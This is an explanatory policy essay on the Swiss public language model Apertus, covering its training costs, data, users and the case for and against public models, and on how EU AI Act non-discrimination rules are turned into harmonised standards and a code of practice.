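Developers train large language models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Alps, the supercomputer in Lugano, has 10,752 of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used up to 4,096 at a time to train the larger Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens. At that scale each processor handled 723 tokens a second, so a run without interruptions would take:

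15 trillion / (4,096 × 723) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

In practice, training takes longer. The team expected a failure every few hours, so the program saved its progress every 250 steps and could restart from the last copy. The team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The original run used about 6 million processor-hours, not counting failures, downtime and slow early stages.

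There doesn't seem to be an official figure for the total cost of Apertus. Swisscom (2025), the project's main corporate partner, lists three sources of funding: more than 10 million processor-hours on Alps, money from the board that oversees the federal institutes of technology, and contributions from companies. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the institutes are putting in 20 million Swiss francs, but this also supports other models. Herzog (2025) reported in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* that the journalist François Pilet attacked the institutes for spending ten million francs on Apertus. Renting 6 million processor-hours at an assumed price of $2 each would cost $12 million, so Pilet's figure is believable for the main training run. The whole project must have cost more, because it also involved salaries, experiments and the smaller model.

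The Apertus technical report names a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. Much of their work had little to do with language. They traced unpredictable slowdowns to a fault in the processors' driver software, and crashes to an error in the Linux operating system. An institution that buys processors may get little use from them unless it also hires people with these skills. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), one expert said that processors are not enough "unless there is somebody that knows how to use them properly". Companies poach skilled technical staff, which leaves some departments relying on one person. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so a country with fewer specialists would find Apertus harder to copy.

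Public developers also have less data. The Apertus team used only publicly available text and excluded pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay out, even if others had collected those pages before the owner objected. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Swissinfo that full openness makes some data unusable and that this affects performance (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). Companies can also learn from how millions of people react to their chatbots. Apertus had no comparable source until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton agreed to share feedback volunteered by users of its Lumo assistant (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

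A model then needs regular updates. For version 1.5 of Apertus, the team trained the larger model on another two trillion tokens. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads the project, told the consultancy ti&m that he plans two releases a year. Openness also takes continuing work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The research group AIAL gave the summary for the first Apertus an A for transparency, the highest grade it had awarded at the time. The summary for version 1.5 got a C, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), mainly because the team said it had used web crawlers but gave no details. The missing details should be easy to add, but someone has to document them for every release.

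### The gap between universities and companies

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so the list isn't a complete count. It has only two European models, from Britain and France, so the Swiss model Apertus apparently isn't on it.

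The gap in computing power between universities and AI companies was already huge in 2024. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 processors in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. Some universities have since bought many more. In November 2025, the University of Texas at Austin passed 5,000 processors and reserved more than 1,000 of them for its own staff and students, according to its announcement, *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI*. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of that year. At that upper limit, the three companies would have had about 800 times as much computing power as one of the best-equipped universities.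 The comparison is rough because the Texas figure counts chips, while Epoch AI's adjusts for how powerful they are.

National supercomputers are larger, but companies now have systems that are larger still. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 of the same type of processor that Alps uses, while a single xAI site, Colossus 1, has 200,000 processors from the same generation, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

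The gap is also growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that computing power grew by 18% a year across more than 50 American universities, 43% in national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates continued for five years, universities would have 2.3 times their initial computing power, and companies nearly 18 times theirs.

Most academics have far fewer computing resources than Texas or Lugano. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting more, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

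A government could rent the computing power to build AI models, if it had the money, instead of owning the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains. But a government might have to rent from companies whose models it wanted an alternative to. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

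A model's performance depends on its data as well as on computing power. OLMo 3.1 Think, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion weights. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, but OLMo performs about as well on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to carefully chosen and cleaned data. The comparison doesn't cover all benchmarks, and Grok 4 dates from 2025, but the result suggests that a public institution can make a useful model for a small fraction of what the largest companies spend.

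### How Apertus compares with commercial models

Estimates of how far Apertus trails differ widely. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Jaggi told ti&m that fully open models trail those with downloadable weights by a few months, and that these trail the best commercial models by a few more. Magnolfi's estimate is more credible because it goes against his company's interest in having customers think well of Apertus. The team's own benchmarks also place the original 70-billion model well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Outside rankings don't help much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives that version no score on its Japanese-language page *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*, citing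 the lack of a public connection for running its tests.

A chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich provides a more practical comparison. Liip, the agency behind it, runs one version on Apertus and another on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released in July 2026. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) gives the automatic scores for answers to real users that summer:

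| | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 287 | 216 |
| At least partly useful | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Good | 59.2% | 86.6% |
| Faithfulness to the city's documents, from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The first Apertus gave good answers only 40.2% of the time, so version 1.5 was a large improvement. The remaining 27-point gap is too big to be chance, but the model doesn't account for all of it. People asked the two systems different questions, and the systems used different software to find relevant documents. When someone asked Apertus for the mayor's name, it replied that the name was not in the documents it had received. Liip also gave Apertus half as much source text per question, because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's.

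Liip also compared both systems' answers to 25 user questions. The average scores were close, at 4.92 out of 6 for Apertus and 5.08 for Luna, but Luna gave 23 good answers and Apertus 19. A city might accept that difference in return for control over its data, but it would find the price harder to accept. A comparison with a larger commercial model would probably be less favourable to Apertus.

### Who uses it

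People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to Ibrahim. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and a company may download it once to serve thousands of people. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, knew of more than 100 adapted versions and at least 70 outside organisations or projects running the model. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is piloting it, ti&m reports. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS. The public can try Apertus through Public AI, which says in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) that it set aside 115,000 processor-hours on 20 clusters for the launch.

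These numbers are respectable for a research project but tiny compared with those of the big commercial chatbots. In Zurich, the Apertus version of the city chatbot answered about 14 questions a day during the three weeks that Liip measured. By September, Liip hadn't used Apertus in any client's project, because it thought the model wasn't ready.

The canton of Ticino is the best-documented government user. Its staff translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and many of the documents are confidential. Staff are allowed to use online translators such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model on translations and installed it in the canton's own data centre. About 100 employees took part in the first test.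 In the company's tests, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 90% to 94%. Without fine-tuning, the larger Apertus scored 92% and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4%. These results show that Apertus is good enough for the job, but not whether it is the best choice, because the article doesn't report a score for a fine-tuned Llama Scout.

The Swiss AI Charter probably matters little here, since a migration officer translating a birth certificate doesn't need the model's views on consensus or gradual change. Ticino chose Apertus for other reasons. Its previous translation tool used a model from the French company Mistral, which had published the weights but not the full training data. Rudi Belotti, who runs the canton's systems, said that a public administration should use ethical software, and that the data behind Apertus had been released for AI training. His claim about the data was slightly overstated,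 because the team relied on website owners to opt out and did not ask them to release their text. Privacy, openness and local control are public values too, and Ticino gets them from how the team built Apertus and where the canton runs it, regardless of what the model says in conversation.

### Public computing programmes

The main public remedy in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to processors, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with private partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced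 that it would run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, using a $35 million federal award over five years.

The award averages $7 million a year and pays for a website, training and coordination, but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Access therefore depends on what federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners provide. The National Science Foundation leads the programme, whose goals include making AI more secure, trustworthy and easier to interpret. Neither Bruch's article nor the foundation's announcement mentions any condition about the values a model should follow. Having no such condition may be wise, because one written by one administration could become a political test under the next, and a researcher studying harmful models might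 need to build a harmful model.

Some American universities share computing hardware. Empire AI, a New York consortium with state funding, had 96 H100 GPUs in its first phase and planned to expand, according to CMSWire's *Universities Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change*. New York University, a member, had 19 requests to use it, and some of its researchers were already working on ways to detect deepfakes. The consortium's stated purpose, AI for the public good, could cover almost any academic project.

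Switzerland sets more specific terms for computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million processor-hours through open calls in 2026, enough for two or three training runs as large as that of Apertus. According to EPFL, each large project needs at least one key participant from the federal institutes, and teams must aim to produce openly available work that benefits society. Teams can get computing time without following the Swiss AI Charter. Users of Apertus don't have to follow it either, because the model's licence lets anyone retrain it for almost any purpose.

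In 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced processors each, nearly ten times as many as Alps. Groups of companies and public bodies would build and run them, and public funders would receive computing time in return for their money. Users would have to obey EU law, which is a much looser condition than a charter. If companies supply most of the money, they will probably get most of the computing time, so the plan could increase European computing power without producing many public models.

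Governments also differ in how they use their computing time. The Netherlands chose to build its own model, GPT-NL, and in 2023 gave three public and non-profit research organisations €13.5 million to train it from scratch on lawfully obtained text. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted several models built by others, including Apertus, to work better in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore decides what to add and doesn't need permission from Apertus's developers in Lausanne and Zurich. It could also train out anything in Apertus's charter that doesn't suit its region.

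### The case for building a public model

Supporters of public models argue that a model can be worth having even if it performs worse than commercial ones, because it can serve as a standard of comparison, a source of bargaining power and a fallback. They don't usually claim that public models will beat commercial ones. Imanol Schlag, another leader of the project, told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

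Apertus is useful as a standard of comparison because researchers can examine what most companies hide. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. With Apertus, a researcher can check whether a false answer came from the training data, or retrain the model without a certain source and see what changes. More than 100 scientific publications already draw on it, Jaggi told ti&m. OLMo is equally open, so researchers would still have a model to study without Apertus, but it is of little use for studying Romansh or Swiss German.

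To illustrate the bargaining argument, suppose a canton values a commercial translation service at 500,000 francs a year and has no other lawful way to translate confidential files. The seller can charge almost that much. If the canton could instead run a public model for 150,000 francs a year and get translations worth 400,000, it would gain 250,000 francs, so it would refuse to pay more than 250,000 for the commercial service. The public model halves the highest price the seller can charge even if the canton never installs it, so counting users underestimates the model's value.

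However, free models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral give the canton the same leverage. A public model adds leverage only if those models are unsuitable, perhaps because they handle Romansh badly or officials don't trust their origins.

Nobody can take back weights that a canton has already downloaded, whoever made them. But companies can stop releasing new models, and old ones gradually become less useful. If that happens, a country can fall back on a public model as long as it has people who know how to train the next one. Those people can also advise regulators and test commercial products, which may be the most lasting benefit of building Apertus.

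### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Critics can reply that a model's values affect only the people who use it. If Apertus handles one conversation for every 10,000 that a commercial chatbot handles, a tiny improvement to the chatbot would do as much good as a large improvement to Apertus. On this view, a public body that wants to change how AI treats most people should put its effort into the systems that most people use.

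A public institution could start by testing existing models. *Expert Evaluation of AI-Based Translation Solutions for the Canton of Bern Administration*, which the canton commissioned from Zurich University of Applied Sciences, compares AI translation systems, including language models. An evaluation like this costs far less than the millions of processor-hours needed to train a model, and other cantons can use the results. It can also show that a commercial product is good enough, though a team that has spent years building an alternative may be reluctant to accept that.

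Adapting an existing model is often a better use of computing power than building one. In Ticino, fine-tuning the small Apertus model raised its score by four points, while the larger model without fine-tuning scored only two points higher than the small one. Most public bodies could afford this kind of fine-tuning. Building a model also takes supercomputing resources from other research, such as climate science and medicine. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about the allocation.

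These alternatives have limits. An evaluation can show that a commercial model gives biased answers about asylum, but the company doesn't have to correct them. A public body can fine-tune a closed model only if the company offers that service, and only within its rules. Ticino was able to adapt a model and keep it in its own data centre because somebody had released the weights. If every government adapted models and none built them, they would all depend on companies to keep releasing weights.

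The evidence so far favours adapting and evaluating existing models for most public bodies. A cantonal hospital or a city government has no reason to train a model from scratch. Building makes more sense for countries that already have a supercomputer and specialists, and that have a need companies neglect, such as a small national language. Even then, the builders should set a target for use and say in advance what they will do if they miss it. The next completely new Apertus will be a good test. Jaggi expected it towards the end of 2026, but by September the official roadmap gave 2027 for version 2.0.

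Countries could also share the most expensive stage of building a model, which is teaching it to predict text. That stage takes nearly all the processor-hours, and the later training that gives the model a charter takes far fewer. Several governments could pay for one fully open base model together, and each could then train its own public values into that model, as AI Singapore has done with its own languages. A Dutch version wouldn't need to inherit Switzerland's preference for gradual change. The partners would still have to agree on which text to train the base model on, and that choice also affects how every later version answers.

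## How do public values become binding rules and technical standards?

A government can influence the values in AI systems without building or adapting a model, by passing a law that binds everyone who sells these systems. The European Union did this in 2024 with the AI Act. The Act uses broad legal phrases, but engineers need more detail, and private organisations are writing most of it as technical standards. The rule against discrimination shows how many decisions remain after the law is passed.

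### Non-discrimination, from the Charter to the Official Journal

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, and EU laws older than the AI Act apply that ban to employers. The AI Act classes recruitment software, such as a program that ranks job applicants, as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, credit and public benefits. Article 10 of the Act requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to examine the system's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is too much.

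The EU relies on **harmonised standards** to give detail to the requirements in its laws. These are technical standards written at the European Commission's request. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The Commission's published FAQ lists ten areas that the request covers, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but discrimination is not among them. JTC 21 deals with discrimination mainly in a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, which accompanies another on the quality of datasets.

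Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. A working group writes a draft, and Commission officials comment on it. Anyone can then comment on the draft through a public enquiry run by the national bodies, which also vote on it. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates a **presumption of conformity**, which means that a product meeting the standard is treated as complying with the law the standard supports. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the product does not comply.

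| Stage | Who decides | What it adds on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and equality laws | EU governments and legislators | A ban on discrimination on listed grounds |
| AI Act, Article 10 | European Parliament and national governments | A duty to look for bias in data and reduce it |
| Request for standards | European Commission | An order for standards on data quality and other areas |
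| Drafting | JTC 21 and the national standards bodies | Definitions, measures of bias and procedures |
| Review and citation | European Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| Use | The provider | The measures and limits for a particular system |

The presumption covers only the parts of the AI Act that the standard addresses, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer under equality law. But the Act lets providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance instead of paying an outside body to do it. The standard may therefore be the only detailed test that anyone applies before the software goes on sale.

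### Who chooses the test for bias?

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a technical job that requires a certificate. Half of the men and 30% of the women have it. For both sexes, the program shortlists 80% of applicants with the certificate and, by mistake, 10% of those without it. It therefore shortlists 90 men (80 + 10) and 62 women (48 + 14).

An existing technical report on bias, CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), covers several measures that a tester could use here:

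- **Equality of opportunity** compares the chances of qualified people in each group. Both are 80%, so the program passes.
- **Predictive equality** compares how often the program wrongly picks unqualified people. Both rates are 10%, so it passes again.
- **Equalized odds** combines these two measures, and the program passes.
- **Demographic parity** compares the share of each group that the program picks. It picks 45% of the men and 31% of the women, so it fails.

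Anyone who chooses demographic parity still has to decide how large a gap to allow. Since 1978, US agencies have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In this example the women's rate is 69% of the men's, so an American regulator would probably look into it.

EU law has no equivalent number. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British employment requirement that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet. It thought this gap did not appear large enough to show indirect discrimination, but left the decision to the British court. Judges can also consider how long a gap has lasted and whether an employer has a good reason for it, which a software test can't easily do. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI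 bias* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges they face.

JTC 21's Working Group 3, on "engineering aspects", is first responsible for turning the value into a measurable test. Its convenor is James Davenport of the University of Bath. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, he outlined the bias standard, marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed", and invited experts to ask their national bodies to nominate them. He had good reason to ask for help because, as *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out, bias and fairness are highly contested concepts even in technical fields.

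Much of the choice then seems likely to pass to the provider. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, the standard covers bias that the provider and the organisation using the system do not want, "according to their specification". This is sensible because engineers need some way to separate intended differences from faults. A breast-cancer screening tool, for example, should treat men and women differently. But the company's own specification then helps determine what counts as a fault. If the specification for a recruitment program never mentions older applicants, its engineers may have little reason to test for age bias. The law would still forbid that bias, but probably nobody would find it until an applicant complained.

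The European Commission's review criteria make the drafters' job harder. In its reply to an inquiry into the process, the Commission explained that a standard's tests should be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that the standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. Drafters can meet both demands when specifying how to measure a steel bolt's strength, but they may not be able to with bias. Setting a limit on the gap between a system's results for men and women means interpreting what the law counts as discrimination, while leaving the limit out lets each provider choose its own.

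BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, argues that standards should not define ethical values at all. This is persuasive when it comes to setting limits, since how large a gap between men and women is acceptable is a political and legal question. But parliaments will not specify how to sample a dataset, so the argument is less persuasive for technical methods. A standard could specify how providers should calculate and publish several measures, and public authorities, advised by equality bodies, could then set limits for hiring, credit and other uses. This would take longer, but it would make the political decision visible, as recommended in the literature on governance-by-design.

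### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

The committee's own survey, from spring 2025, seems to contradict this. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. But the survey can't settle the dispute, because too few people replied. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports replies from only 146 of 195 eligible participants. With a bare majority of 74 respondents from outside industry, the non-industry share of all 195 could range from 38%, if the 49 people who didn't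 reply all came from industry, to 63%, if none of them did. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients.

Membership is also a poor guide to influence. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event, the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The 34 national standards bodies hold the votes, so the unions would need an expert in each country to affect every vote. The unions have the right to give a formal opinion on a draft, but they describe it as having "limited teeth" and rarely use it.

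The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average for work on all subjects. The unions' share is €366,000, which has to cover everything from machinery to software, whereas a large technology company can assign several people to AI alone.

The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly reasonable, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to follow the standards. Groups outside big business also hold some important positions. A small-business organisation leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management, and the European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that investigates biased software, also take part. These groups can argue for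 a stricter test of bias, but the public can't see whether they did or who opposed them.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about that secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

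The legal argument starts with a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and cracks appeared when minerals in the rock swelled. The resulting contract dispute depended partly on the standard. Private experts had written it, but the Commission had requested it, had a duty to monitor the work in detail and had published a reference to it.

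In 2024 the court went further in a case about toy-safety standards brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. It found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the public has a right to read these rules, it should also know who writes them.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They advise on the law but don't draft the standards. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

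The Commission conceded little on openness. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the toy-safety ruling does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. The Commission doesn't know who employs the experts. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

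The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning those companies, but it doesn't apply to disclosing which experts work for them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. Publishing a list of employers would probably not reduce sales of standards.

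Hennessy and Mügge (2026), two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, suggest in *European standardization in flux* that officials have been more active than the word "observer" implies. They write that the EU wants private experts to do the detailed work but also wants to control the result, because the details are political. They report that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways in discussions of AI standards, especially on fundamental rights, and they warn that this could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Part of their evidence comes from off-the-record interviews, so readers can't check all of it. An official who defends fundamental rights in a closed meeting may well improve the standard, but outsiders can't judge what the official asked for.

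Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether people also have a right to see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could require of the standards bodies.

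Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the process more transparent, and made several suggestions. The decision gives the campaigners a stronger argument for openness, but they still don't have the minutes because the ombudsman can't force an institution to act.

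### Wider participation and faster drafting

The committee had already tried to involve more people. In January 2023 it set up a task group on inclusiveness, led by the trade unions. The group ran the membership survey and publishes a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the ombudsman. The newsletter explains what each draft covers, which helps outsiders decide when to comment, but confidentiality rules prevent it from printing the drafts.

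In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC also signed an agreement with the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which studies discrimination and other abuses. FRA will contribute research and legal expertise to JTC 21. This fills a gap, because a committee of engineers may know many ways to measure bias without knowing which kinds courts treat as unlawful. The announcement mentions cooperation but no vote or veto for the agency, so its influence will depend on whether the drafters take its advice.

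Meanwhile, pressure to finish the standards has narrowed participation in drafting them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group of already active experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the standards bodies would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. But even if an equality body pointed out a serious flaw during the enquiry, companies could still rely on the flawed version until the committee finished a new one.

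The enquiry gives outsiders some power. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its first vote in January 2026 because too few national bodies supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft received 1,288 comments, which the committee worked through before a five-day meeting in London.

### The standards that exist so far

A revised version of that draft, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard sets out how providers should organise their work to meet the Act's requirements. It can help a company ensure that somebody tests for bias, but it doesn't provide the test. Because the standard is now part of EU law, the public should have a right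 to read it under the toy-safety ruling.

The other standards are still in development. A list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité site includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias. The draft of the bias standard from DIN, the German standards body, is dated November 2026, two years after DIN opened its project. JTC 21 has also published a standard on the skills that professional AI ethicists need.

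These delays have changed the law itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records the missed deadlines:

- The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025.
- It updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the standards bodies also missed.
- In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.
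- The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and gave the missing standards as one of the reasons.

Providers of recruitment software, credit scoring and similar systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. The deadline for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

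There is a good case for the postponement, because without standards companies would have to guess what "appropriate measures" means, which is harder for small ones that can't pay lawyers to help. But the arrangement also lets a private committee's slow progress delay a right that legislators have already voted for, so people who apply for jobs in 2027 will have less protection because experts couldn't agree in 2025.

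If no suitable standard exists, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Limits on bias for a few important uses, such as hiring, would be a good place to start, because the Commission's proposals would be public and it would have to defend them.

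### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

The code came from a much more open process. In 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Many were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late. Anyone could read the drafts and see what had changed, whereas the public sees a draft of the bias standard only when the committee has nearly finished.

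Companies still had better access than most participants. Model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged treatment. Many developers also lobbied for a simpler code with fewer obligations.

The second draft of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Discrimination appears only among the examples of other risks that they should consider. The drafts don't show whose comments led to the change, and some experts preferred a short list focused on catastrophes. But companies had wanted this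 kind of change, and it gave one of Europe's most widely shared values a weaker place in the code.

An open process did not produce a stronger rule on discrimination. JTC 21 works mostly in private, yet it is writing an entire standard on bias because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to address it. The wording of the law may matter more than how openly experts work out the details.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide.

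The code also needs interpretation. Its Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks. Developers must also give those people enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report that explains what this means and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. An inspector can confirm that a company has named a risk officer, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone listens to that person.

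### Can regulators check compliance?

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing most of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They now need people who can tell whether a company's claims are true.

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has shown that it can assess standards. For many other products the Commission has relied on outside consultants to review standards, but for AI it uses its own staff, with help from its research service. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft from JTC 21 and found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The officials also rejected using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, because they concluded that its idea of risk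 and its goals differed too much from those of the AI Act.

Testing a system takes different skills. To check the recruitment program in the earlier example, an inspector would need the applicants' data, a reliable record of who was qualified, and enough statistical training to recognize that the program passes three measures and fails another. National authorities, which vary considerably in size and experience, will do most of this work. Equality bodies can ask for a provider's technical documents, and Equinet's guide explains what to look for in them. Many of these bodies have more lawyers than data scientists, so the guide may be as useful to them as the legal power to request the documents.

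The AI Office can also draw on outside advice. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert it to dangerous models. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI. A separate Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Without its own specialists, it would have to trust much of what the companies tell it.

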